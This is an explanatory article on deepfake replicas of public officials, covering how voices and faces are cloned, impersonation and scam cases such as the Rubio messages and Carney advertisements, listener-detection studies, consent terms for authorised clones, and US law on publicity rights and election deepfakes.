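# Consent and control over digital replicas of public officials

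## What is a digital replica of a public official, and whom can it harm?

A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated voice or image of an identifiable person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Most newspapers call it a "deepfake". A public official is anyone who holds elected or appointed public office, such as a prime minister, a judge or a city councillor. Candidates and former officials face many of the same fakes, but the law often treats them differently.

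The definition excludes a human lookalike, or an actor who impersonates Donald Trump, because no computer generated the likeness. It also excludes a genuine clip that somebody has slowed down or cut short to change its meaning. Such a clip can mislead as badly as any deepfake, but the official did speak the words in it. A text chatbot that imitates an official's writing style is excluded too, because it copies neither a voice nor a face. If an editor uses AI to swap one word in a real speech, only the new word is a replica. If a minister approves a script and a model reads it out in the minister's voice, the recording is still a replica despite the minister's consent, because the minister never spoke the words.

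### How software copies a voice and a face

Voice cloning means making a model speak in a particular person's voice, using a recording of that voice. A company first trains a speech model on recordings of many speakers, until the model can produce fluent speech and represent the differences between voices (pitch, timbre, accent, pace) as a set of numbers. To copy another person's voice, a user uploads a recording, and the software computes the numbers for that voice. The user then types any text, and the model generates audio of it with those vocal characteristics. Many tools need no further training to do this, so copying a voice is quick.

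A voice can be cloned from a short recording. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned each speaker's voice from answers to two prompts, using ElevenLabs, a commercial service that sold instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, cloned the voices of 100 public figures from conversational clips, in a collection whose recordings average under twelve seconds.

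Software can make a talking video from a single photograph and an audio track, often of a cloned voice. It encodes the appearance of the face, then predicts the lip, jaw and head movements to match each fraction of a second of sound. An image generator then draws the frames one by one, keeping the appearance steady while the movement changes. Some newer video models do all of this in one system, using a photograph, a soundtrack and a written description of the scene.

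Unlike a private person, an official cannot hope to keep recordings scarce. Legislatures broadcast their debates, ministers hold press conferences, and campaigns publish hours of footage for people to watch. Tang and Groh took their real recordings of public figures from interviews and podcasts already on YouTube, so they needed nothing from the figures themselves. An official who wants control over replicas therefore has to get it later, when a replica is made, published or used.

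### Who uses replicas, and who pays for it

Some officials commission replicas of themselves to reach more people, for instance by delivering a speech in languages they do not speak. Any harm would fall on the audience, who may think the official is speaking unless they are told that the delivery is machine-generated.

Satire may well humiliate the official, but it does not harm viewers who get the joke. The harm to viewers begins when the clip spreads beyond the comedy account that posted it to people who do not know it is a joke.

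Campaign attacks aim to mislead voters, as in the January 2024 robocall in which a cloned President Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Fabricated statements do similar damage outside campaigns. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) describes a fake video of Mark Carney that drew over two million views on TikTok. Some commenters showed no sign of suspecting it was fake, and after the original was gone from TikTok, DFRLab still found four posts with other versions. The video wronged Carney by attributing to him words he never said, but it did greater harm to viewers who now hold a false belief about what a head of government said.

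False endorsements use an official's authority to sell something. In India, fraudsters ran Facebook and Instagram advertisements in which fake versions of Prime Minister Narendra Modi and state chief ministers promoted welfare schemes that did not exist, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026). People who responded lost money through the country's instant payment system.

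Other fraudsters approach victims directly instead of advertising. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a Zoom call in which a fake prime minister of Singapore helped to defraud a man of US$3.8 million. Officials can also be the targets. In October 2026 Mexican authorities arrested a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, members of his family and a bodyguard on suspicion of using cloned voices to extort judges, governors and staff of the presidency (agency report in Jamaica Observer, *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices*, 2026).

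The remaining use is impersonation to obtain information, such as a password, a document or a candid remark. It puts at risk whoever trusts the voice, along with the government or colleagues whose secrets that person holds.

### The Rubio messages

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the encrypted messaging app Signal with a display name that looked like a State Department email address for Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The address was not his real one, according to The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*, a reprint of the Washington Post report that broke the story. By early July, the impostor had contacted at least five people outside the department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and invited one by text message to talk on Signal.

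On 3 July the State Department sent a cable warning all its diplomatic and consular posts that someone was using AI to impersonate Marco Rubio. *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* (CBS News) quoted the department's view that the impostor probably hoped to manipulate recipients into giving up information or access to accounts. The department did not name a culprit. Little came of the incident, though it often appears in lists of alarming deepfakes. One official told the Associated Press that the hoaxes had been unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", as Lee (2025) reported in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*. In the cable the department described voicemails and a text, so the recipients could not test the impostor in live conversation. The department said it was concerned that information already shared with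 a recipient could leak if the impostor got into that person's accounts.

In a similar case weeks earlier, elected officials and business executives received calls and texts from someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. Some heard a voice that sounded like hers, and the caller seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone. The FBI had warned in May 2025 of a campaign targeting current and former officials that had been under way since April. CyberScoop reported that in December the FBI moved the campaign's start date back to 2023 and added officials' relatives and personal acquaintances to the list of targets. After the first contact, the requests range from discussing current events and US policy to sending copies of personal documents and wiring money, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of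 Senior U.S. Officials* (2025).

Senior administration officials really did use Signal for government business, which helped the impostors. In 2025, a voicemail from the secretary of state on a consumer app did not look as odd as it should have. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to ask the State Department what it was doing to prevent a repeat and whether it would adopt a way to authenticate its messages.

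### The Carney advertisements

In the summer of 2025 Judy Skene, an 86-year-old retired pharmacist in Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, saw a Facebook advertisement in which Mark Carney appeared to recommend a cryptocurrency platform. The fake Carney told her that the Bank of Canada would back a $350 investment. Foran (2026) reported her story for CTV News in *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam*.

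Skene clicked, signed up and paid the $350. Then someone phoned to say the money had already tripled. Over the next few months she invested everything she had, including $300,000 she raised by mortgaging her condominium. A fake account showed her savings almost doubling. After the last payment the calls stopped. She had lost about $900,000 (Canadian). A friend, Pat Probert, told CTV that Skene's condominium fees and insurance payments were bouncing. Skene has no children or other relatives and had meant to leave her money to charities.

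These figures rest on what Skene and Probert told reporters, but nothing in the public record contradicts them. The replica only got Skene to pay $350. The rest of the fraud relied on months of telephone calls and a convincing website, which older investment frauds used without AI. The fake Carney gave Skene a first reason to trust the scheme, and it could do the same for everyone who saw the advertisement.

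Such advertisements were common well before she saw hers. In *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI*, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues found over 40 Facebook pages running AI-generated advertisements disguised as news reports during the Canadian election campaign of spring 2025. A follow-up from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, reports that nearly 40% of the advertisers disclosed no location and none claimed to be in Canada. Several of the linked sites showed the fake news only to visitors with Canadian internet addresses and something harmless to everyone else, which makes the scam hard for a reviewer in California to detect. Meta, which owns Facebook, had removed about half of the pages by the end of 24 April, but slightly altered versions of the Carney videos reappeared.

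### Can listeners tell?

Voice replicas would be less of a concern if people could tell them from real recordings. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people can distinguish a human recording from a synthetic one, and whether they can tell if two recordings come from the same person.

Barrington and colleagues tested whether listeners mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker's and whether they can tell that it is AI-generated. They cloned the voices of 220 people living in the United States and recruited 604 listeners. One group of 304 heard two clips in a row and judged whether the same person was speaking, without any warning that some voices might be artificial. Given a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar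 voices. The other 300 heard single clips and labelled each one real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%.

Newer experiments also suggest that people are poor at telling synthetic voices from real ones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, had 50 people sort 40 real voices and 40 clones. The listeners labelled 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones "human", a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had removed breaths and glitches from the clips, so this is close to a best case for a forger. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, reused those voices with 172 listeners aged 18 to 30, who could play each clip only once. They got 54% right,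 and their confidence did not predict their accuracy. The same people scored 65% on still photographs of faces. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, used scam-call scripts and found accuracy of only 37.5%, but this is very weak evidence because the study had 22 listeners and used generic synthetic voices instead of clones.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest test of whether a recording sounds human. In an online game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments on speech from 138 synthesis systems, and the paper compares the results with those of a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, although it was only 61.3% for commercial services, close to what Barrington and colleagues measured. Accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become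 more suspicious of everything. They may well be right, but the players were volunteers, and the newer game drew some of its real clips from collections published after 2021, so the clips could explain part of the fall. If people are more suspicious, an official can do harm without any replica by dismissing a genuine, embarrassing recording as a fake, and much of the public will find the denial plausible.

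None of these experiments specifically used politicians' voices, which matters because people know their president's voice better than a stranger's. Tang and Groh come closest, with 1,290 listeners who compared recordings of 100 American public figures. Listeners heard a clone and a real recording as the same person 59% of the time, against 69% for two real recordings from different occasions and 26% for two different people. The clones were therefore not much less convincing than real recordings. Fame gave listeners limited help, since in about four trials out of five they could not pick the speaker's name from a list of four. Barrington and colleagues also cite an earlier study of political speeches in which people spotted fabrications with at least 80% accuracy, although they did worse on sound alone. A well-known leader in full video may be the hardest target to fake, while a voicemail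 from a cabinet secretary or regional governor gives the listener much less to judge by.

The laboratory numbers may also overstate how well people detect fake voices, because listeners in most of these experiments knew that some of the voices were fake, while Skene did not.

### From model provider to audience

A harmful replica involves four parties besides the official it imitates. The model provider builds and supplies the model or tool. The maker uses it to produce a particular replica. The platform is the service where users post or find the replica, and the audience sees or hears it. The official may be the last to learn of it. In Skene's case, nobody has publicly identified the provider or the maker, which leaves Facebook as the only party that is easy to approach. The Rubio voicemails were sent privately over Signal, so they had no platform in the usual sense, and no outsider could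 see them and complain.

The law offers several tools, each with its own claimant.

| Legal tool | What it does | Who usually invokes it |
|---|---|---|
| Right of publicity (United States) | Gives a person control over commercial use of name, image or voice, mostly under state law | The person shown |
| Personality rights (India, Europe) | Protect a person's identity, dignity and image | The person shown |
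| Data protection | Limits what others may do with a recognisable face or voice as personal data | The person shown, or a regulator |
| Defamation | Gives a remedy for false statements that damage reputation | The person shown |
| Impersonation and fraud law | Punishes posing as someone else, or deceiving people out of money | Prosecutors, or the person deceived |
| Disclosure rules | Require a label or notice that material is artificial | A regulator, for the benefit of the audience |

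Most of these rights belong to the official, but in the Carney case most of the loss fell on someone else. *Your Face Is Not Yours*, a 2026 post on the blog SmarterArticles, argues that under Canadian law Carney, who lost no money, has the clearest claim over the use of his likeness, while Skene has a fraud claim against people she cannot find. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 overview of American law from the law firm Wiley, treats the right of publicity as a protection against unauthorised commercial use and leaves candidate impersonation and political advertising to a separate, fast-growing body of state law. A fake clip of a governor selling cryptocurrency can therefore fall under a different statute from a fake clip of the governor attacking a rival, even if the same person made both with the same tool.

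## What happens when an official agrees to be replicated?

Some officials arrange for a replica of themselves. Even though they agreed to the replica itself, it can later be used for something they didn't agree to, and nobody asks the audience for its consent.

### Two officials who cloned their own voices

Jennifer Wexton represented a Virginia district in the US House of Representatives. Doctors diagnosed her with Parkinson's disease in April 2023 and later changed the diagnosis to progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare neurological disorder, after which she announced that she would not seek re-election (Latin Times, 2024). The disease left her unable to speak clearly, and for a time she used text-to-speech software with a robotic voice. When she used it on the House floor, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs contacted her staff. With her approval, her staff sent them more than an hour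 of recordings from before her diagnosis, according to TechRadar's *A US Congresswoman lost her voice to disease*. The clone was ready within days.

She used it to address the House on 25 July 2024, and told members they were hearing a cloned voice. ABC News' *A neurological disorder stole her voice* described the speech as probably the first floor speech given that way. According to Michigan Public (2024), she said she used to cringe at hearing herself in her campaign advertisements, but that hearing "the new AI of my old voice" was "music to my ears". She also used the cloned voice for her farewell speech in December.

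Wexton's use of a replica is hard to fault because she was in the room, the speech was hers, and her listeners knew about the software. Her speeches still count as replicas, but it would be unreasonable to say she didn't give them.

Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, had less need of a voice clone and told fewer people about it. In October 2023 he mentioned to reporters that New Yorkers had been getting automated calls in which his voice spoke Spanish, Mandarin, Yiddish and other languages, though he is fluent only in English. His office made the calls by giving the software text in each language, according to *NYC Mayor Adams Uses AI Voice Clone for Multilingual Robocalls* (2023). The calls encouraged people to apply for city jobs or come to community events, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Language Log's *More AI shenanigans*.

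The calls did not mention AI, or that the mayor speaks only English. Adams said in Brooklyn Eagle's *Can New York's mayor speak Mandarin?* (2023) that people kept stopping him in the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin. This is only an anecdote, but Adams had little reason to invent it, and it suggests that the calls fooled people. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York watchdog group, condemned the calls as unethical and misleading to residents, according to the Associated Press (2023).

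### The actress and the minister

The most extensive public dispute over the limits of consent involves a private person whose likeness a government put into public office. Anila Bisha, an Albanian actress with a 30-year career, agreed in early 2025 to lend her face and voice to Diella, a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal for official documents. She talked for hours without a break so that the software could capture her mouth movements. Within months Diella had handled nearly a million interactions, and people congratulated Bisha on it, according to AFP's *The woman fighting to reclaim her face from Albania's 'AI minister'* (2026).

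In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella was now a minister, responsible for keeping corruption out of public tenders. Within days parliament watched a video in which Bisha's double, in traditional dress, gave a speech. Bisha said she had known nothing about it and cried when she saw it. In October Rama told a conference in Berlin that Diella was pregnant with 83 children, one for each of his party's members of parliament.

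Bisha says her contract covered only the e-Albania assistant and obliged state institutions to protect her personal data, including her image and voice. She had signed it with a company called Aleat, and it ran until 31 December 2025, according to Himara.gr's *Albania's AI Minister in court for impersonation*. In February 2026 she sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, the state information agency and a state-owned company called Apel, according to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026).

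If the actor's account of the contract is right, the government went beyond it twice, first by giving the avatar a political job and then by keeping the avatar after the contract expired. In mid-February Diella's picture was still in the first row of the cabinet list on the government's website (Bytyci and Goga, 2026, *Albanian actor sues government for using her image as "AI minister"*). The government denies using the actor's likeness improperly and calls the suit "nonsense". In the replies that the press quoted, it cited no clause that allowed the new role.

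On 23 February an administrative court refused to suspend the use of Bisha's image, a ruling that decided only whether the avatar had to be withdrawn before a trial. Her lawyer said the main suit would follow within days and claim €1 million in damages. Rama has continued to use the avatar, and he presented Diella to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

Bisha has been harassed online and has received unwanted attention in the street. "People who don't like the prime minister, now they also hate me," she told Bytyci and Goga. EFE's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that prosecutors are investigating alleged bid-rigging by the agency that built Diella, so Bisha's face now promotes clean procurement for an agency suspected of corrupting it.

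### What a permission has to settle

Bisha's dispute is mostly about purpose, because the face, voice and name stayed the same while the job changed. Permission for "government digital services" might well have covered both jobs, but permission for "the assistant on the e-Albania portal" plainly covers only one. Officials face the same problem inside their own offices. A mayor who approves a clone to advertise job fairs may later hear it defending a tax increase. It is safer to list the permitted uses and require new consent for any others. A flood warning in nine languages is perhaps the best use proposed for this technology, and the list can include emergency warnings from the start to avoid delay. If an emergency requires an unlisted use, a serving mayor can usually be reached by phone.

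The official also has to approve the words. Speechwriters have long written for politicians, and many offices sign routine letters with a machine that copies the official's signature. Readers of such a letter can conclude only that the official stands behind it, but people who hear a replica will think the official said those words in that tone. An official recording in person can refuse to read a line, and approving each script restores that chance. Approval works badly for calls like those from Adams's office, because a mayor who does not know Mandarin cannot check a Mandarin recording. A second translator would catch most mistakes by translating the finished audio back into English.

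Approving scripts does not work for a chatbot, because it composes its answers as people ask questions. Bisha's recordings were meant to let the assistant respond naturally to users, so she was agreeing to sentences that nobody had written yet. An official who lends a face to such a system can limit its subjects, read samples of its conversations and insist on a switch to turn it off, but cannot approve each answer beforehand. Since an official's casual remarks can become news or be taken for policy, this lack of approval is a good reason to keep chatbots to factual questions about services or not to lend a face to one.

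An end date is easier to write down than to enforce. It is useless unless someone has to act on that day, for example by deleting the voice model and confirming the deletion in writing. Bisha's case also suggests that a likeness becomes harder to take back as the borrower relies on it more. A government could quickly and cheaply replace the face of a little-known help assistant. Once the face belongs to a minister whom the prime minister shows off abroad, the government has a motive to fight its removal, because losing it would be embarrassing.

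Withdrawing consent before the end date raises the same difficulty. If the company and the office both cooperate, they can stop using the voice model and remove the copies on the office's own website, but they cannot recall recordings that people have already saved or forwarded. Since withdrawal mainly affects future use, an official should be free to withdraw without giving a reason. Advertisers commonly reserve the right to drop a celebrity who disgraces the brand, and people who lend their faces to a government need the right to withdraw if that government disgraces them. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would set its own terms for such licences.

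Securing the recordings used to make a replica may be the most urgent question for a private person, but it matters less for an official, whose recordings are already public, as Wexton's floor speeches were. A thief would gain more from access to the office's telephone line or official accounts. The impostor who posed as Susie Wiles apparently had the contacts from her phone, which probably helped as much as the voice did.

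Authorising a clone makes it harder for an official to disown a damaging synthetic clip. An official who has never used a clone can say that any such clip is a forgery, but one whose staff generate clips every week has to show that they did not generate this one. The remedy is a log of every clip that records the script, the date and the name of the approver. A log that only the official's staff can see will persuade only people who already trust them, so the company that runs the software should keep a matching record.

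Finally, the permission should name the people who may use the clone and forbid them to pass it on. Bisha signed with a company, and her face was later used for a cabinet minister. Adams's calls came from the mayor's office and concerned city business, but if his campaign had used the same voice model, it would have been using a city tool to promote a candidate. Letting a party hold the clone is riskier than letting an office hold it, because parties fall out with their leaders. A leader who resigns in protest at the party's direction should not have to hear its next appeal for donations in their own voice.

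### Does the voice belong to the person or the office?

The argument for giving the office control of a replica is that the office often pays for it and uses it for public work. On this view, a cloned voice is official equipment, and a departing minister has no more right to take it than to take speeches that civil servants wrote or to withdraw old press releases.

Wexton's case shows the problem with an office owning an official's voice clone. She still had the illness that had taken her speech when she left Congress. If her office had owned the clone, she would have had to give up the closest thing she had to her own voice at that point. Her case is extreme, but the same reasoning applies to healthy officials. An official's voice is still their own after a successor takes over the office, and they have to live with whatever a clone of it says.

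When an official leaves, the office should keep the clips the official approved while in office, which are public records, with their dates and a note that software produced the voice. The power to make new clips should end that day. A clone of a former mayor announcing next month's job fair would falsely imply that the former mayor is still in charge, even if every detail of the job fair were correct. A former official who wants to keep helping can give new permission as a private citizen.

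Diella complicates this a little because the official is a character. The Albanian government can reasonably claim the name, the software and the job, and it could keep all three while giving the avatar another face. That would separate Bisha's claim from the government's. It would not satisfy critics who object to calling software a minister, and Bisha herself asked the court to block Diella as a minister.

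When an official dies, the only person who could approve a replica's script is gone. An official can leave instructions and name someone to carry them out, but that person can only guess what the official would have thought about later events. A party would have every reason to guess in its own favour. If a replica of a revered founder praises the current leader, the founder can no longer refuse or retract the endorsement. Permission to generate new speech should therefore lapse at death unless the official agreed in writing to a particular use. Using the clone to read out a letter that the official wrote is much less serious, provided the audience knows that a clone is reading it.

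### The audience did not agree to anything

All of these terms protect the person being replicated, but they do little for the people who receive the calls. Adams fully consented to his calls, and they still left some New Yorkers believing that their mayor spoke Mandarin. The advertised jobs were real, so nobody lost money. But a voter may reasonably think better of a politician who has learned the language of her neighbourhood, and Adams had not learned it.

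The fake President Biden call that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote was far worse than anything Adams's office sent out, because Biden had not agreed to it and its message was harmful. To listeners, though, the two kinds of call are much alike. In each, a familiar voice says something its owner never said, with no warning that it is synthetic. Undisclosed official calls also teach people that a synthetic-sounding message from a politician may well be genuine, which helps future impostors.

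Mark Carney's consent to appear in that cryptocurrency advertisement would not have prevented Judy Skene from losing her savings either, although she would have known whom to sue.

Audiences need to be told when they are hearing a replica. Wexton told hers in one sentence, and a phone call can do the same in its first few seconds, in the language of the call. Whether the law should require this is a separate question about labelling duties. The best argument for the Adams calls is that they brought city information to people who might have ignored a message in English. A disclosed clone would do that just as well, and so would a city employee who speaks Mandarin. Disclosure would only have removed the impression that Adams spoke Mandarin himself.

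Disclosure has limits, as Diella shows. Rama never hid that his minister was software, but Bisha says people in the street still call her Diella and treat her as "just another minister of the government".

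## What can an American official stop under the law as it stands?

An American official has the most legal power to stop a replica that sells a product and the least to stop one that makes a political point. This is partly because Americans' right to control the use of their names and faces grew out of disputes about advertising. The other reason is that judges applying the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, protect speech about people in office more strongly than almost any other kind.

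### A right that grew out of advertising

In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait had appeared on 25,000 posters for Franklin Mills flour. The backlash led the state legislature to ban the use of a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent the next year. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) traces the American right from there. Each state sets its own version, and by one count only 35 recognised the right in 2020.

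Section 3344 of California's Civil Code is one of the two statutes that litigants use most. It lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in advertising or on products without consent. A successful plaintiff gets $750 or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus the profits from the use. California judges have also developed a broader common-law right that, unlike the statute, covers imitated voices.

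In Midler v. Ford Motor Co. (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the singer Bette Midler could sue Ford and its advertising agency for appropriating her identity. The agency had wanted her for a car commercial, and when she turned it down, it hired one of her former backup singers to imitate her. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000. California's right-of-publicity statute did not help her, because it covers only the use of a person's actual voice, and the voice in the commercial was the backup singer's.

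A defendant can also argue that a cloned voice is only an imitation and falls outside the statute, because nobody recorded the official saying the words. Midler's broader claim avoids that argument, but the court framed its rule around professional singers with distinctive and widely known voices. A president would probably qualify by analogy, but a county treasurer might not. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 removes the doubt in that state by covering simulated voices.

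An advertisement in which a fake governor recommends a cryptocurrency is therefore close to a textbook violation of the right of publicity. If Mark Carney were governor of a state with a strong version of that right, he could sue the people behind the advertisement that Judy Skene saw, but he would have to find them first, and the right would not help him do that.

### What officials give up

The right is narrower when the person shown holds office. Section 3344(d) of the California Civil Code requires no consent for a use connected with "any news, public affairs, or sports broadcast or account, or any political campaign". Without this exemption, a senator could stop a newspaper from printing her photograph, or stop an opponent from putting it in an attack ad next to her voting record. The exemption is sensible for real photographs, but its wording does not distinguish them from a fabricated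 speech, so a rival campaign that clones the senator's voice can at least argue that it never needed her consent.

New York's statute has no such list, and Mayor Rudy Giuliani tried to use it. In 1997 New York Magazine bought space on city buses for an advertisement that called the magazine "possibly the only good thing in New York Rudy hasn't taken credit for". The mayor's office objected that the magazine was using his name to sell copies without his consent, and the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the buses, took the advertisements down. In New York Magazine v. MTA (1998), the federal appeals court in New York ruled for the magazine, holding that a public authority could not suppress the advertisement in advance without the procedural safeguards that the First Amendment requires.

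The ruling was about what the transit authority had done, so it did not settle whether Giuliani could have won his own suit against the magazine. The advertisement promoted a product and used the mayor's name, plainly without his consent, which should have favoured a right of publicity claim. But it was also a joke about how he governed, which made such a claim harder.

In 2004, while Arnold Schwarzenegger was governor of California, his production company sued an Ohio firm that sold a bobblehead doll of him in a business suit, carrying an assault rifle. The firm argued that a doll of a sitting governor was political expression. The two sides settled that summer and the firm could keep selling the doll without the gun, so no court decided whether a former film star keeps control over the commercial use of his likeness once he is governor. The answer might have depended on the rifle, because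 it alluded to his film roles rather than his work as governor.

The Supreme Court has decided only one case on the right of publicity. In 1977 it sided, by five votes to four, with a human cannonball named Hugo Zacchini against a television station that had broadcast his entire 15-second act. He argued that people who had seen the act on television would not pay to see it at the fair. The public does not pay to attend a governor's press conference, so this reasoning offers officials very little.

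### What the First Amendment protects

An official who cannot rely on the right of publicity might turn to defamation, the usual remedy for a damaging falsehood. The Supreme Court made that remedy much harder for officials to use in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), which requires them to prove that the speaker made a false statement with "actual malice". This means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of whether the speaker acted out of spite.

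Defamation is slightly easier to prove against the maker of a replica than in most cases, because whoever typed the script into a voice-cloning tool knows that the governor never spoke it. People who forward the clip usually do not know this, and carelessness is not enough to make them liable. The official must also show damage to reputation, which rules out many fakes. For example, a clip of a senator endorsing a popular bill she opposes may mislead thousands of voters but is unlikely to be defamatory.

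Officials also cannot win damages just because a fake is cruel. In 1983 Hustler magazine printed a mock liquor advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. Small print at the bottom marked it as a parody. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader would take the advertisement as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. In Hustler v. Falwell (1988) the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award, holding that public figures and public officials cannot recover for emotional distress caused by a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The Court wanted to protect political cartoonists, whose work is often unkind. The same rule protects a replica that viewers recognise as a joke.

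For fakes that viewers do believe, the leading case concerns a lie that a local official told about himself. Xavier Alvarez, an elected member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal statute that made the claim a crime. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the statute by six votes to three. Four of the six justices in the majority rejected the idea that false speech is unprotected simply because it is false. The other two, in an opinion by Justice Stephen Breyer, applied a less strict test but still found the law too broad. Governments may punish lies that do a specific harm, as they do with fraud, perjury and defamation. They may also punish people who impersonate a government officer, and the leading opinion cited a ban on such impersonation as an example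 of a legitimate law.

After Alvarez, a legislature cannot defend a ban on political deepfakes just because deepfakes are false. If the law singles out speech by its subject or message, judges apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive law would protect that interest.

### What courts have done with election-deepfake laws

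Several states have nevertheless passed laws against deceptive synthetic media in elections. The challengers were mostly satirists, along with the social network X and a Montana political committee. The results so far vary more than headlines about laws being "struck down" or "upheld" suggest.

| Law | Result | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (people who distribute deepfakes) | Struck down, August 2025; injunction covers the named plaintiffs only | First Amendment; vagueness |
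| California AB 2655 (large platforms) | Blocked for X and Rumble, August 2025 | Section 230, a federal statute |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Held unconstitutional, January 2026 | First Amendment |
| Minnesota section 609.771 | Injunction refused on appeal, February 2026 | Delay and standing; constitutionality undecided |
| Montana SB 25 | Preliminary injunction for the plaintiffs only, September 2026 | Likely violation of the First Amendment |

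The California cases began with Christopher Kohls, a satirist who posts as Mr Reagan. In July 2024 he published a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which a clone of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and in September signed two bills. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to their own account, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

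AB 2839 covered realistic fakes that showed a candidate or elected official doing or saying something they had not, if the fake was reasonably likely to harm the person's reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received such a fake could sue. The state defended the law by comparing it to defamation and fraud law. Judge John Mendez rejected the comparison in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). He reasoned that defamation requires harm, while this law required only a likelihood of harm. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result, and this law required neither. The law was also one-sided, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one.

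Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in honest elections, and he cited the fake Biden robocall as an example of the danger. He ruled against the state because he thought it had less restrictive options, such as fact-checking, public education and existing defamation law. He also rejected the law's exemption for parody, which required a disclaimer that would have filled the whole screen on many of Kohls's videos. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The state argued that the law was clear, but its lawyer took no position when Mendez asked whether it covered the Harris video.

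The weakest part of the opinion is its confidence in the alternatives. The state's expert testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the system on X that lets users attach corrections to posts. Such corrections may work for a video that circulates for weeks, but they are little help to a candidate whose cloned voice reaches voters by telephone on the Sunday before a Tuesday election. The opinion still leaves more room for regulation than its rhetoric suggests. Mendez proposed that California might ban demonstrable falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting, or false speech that actually interferes with voters. He suggested it might also limit the right to sue to candidates who had actually been harmed.

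AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive election material, failed for a different reason. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Judge Mendez held that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, and he did not rule on the First Amendment claims.

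A Section 230 ruling limits who can be held responsible for a fake but doesn't protect the person who made it, and Congress could undo it with an ordinary statute. A First Amendment ruling does protect the maker, and Congress and state legislatures can't reverse it. They can only try again with a narrower law. The Section 230 ruling may still be the bigger obstacle for an official who wants a clip removed, because the platform is often the only party the official can find. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that California has asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate the platform law. Kohls's lawyers filed their side's answer in March 2026 and still list the case as open.

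Hawaii's law met the same objections as AB 2839. It banned distributing deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of changing how people vote, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and a local woman who wanted to post AI-generated pictures of Governor Josh Green, including one of him holding a sign reading "Free speech is cancelled", challenged the law. The state's lawyers said the law did not cover satire but never promised not to prosecute.

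Judge Shanlyn Park held that a mere risk of harm was too speculative a reason to punish political speech. She also noted that candidates would not sue over fakes that helped them, so in practice only critics would be sued. She thought that teaching voters to recognise deepfakes would serve the state's purpose. The state's own expert agreed that it would help, but warned that it would cost more than a ban. Such teaching might help with crude images, but it is less likely to help with voices, since even listeners who had been told to expect clones did little better than guessing.

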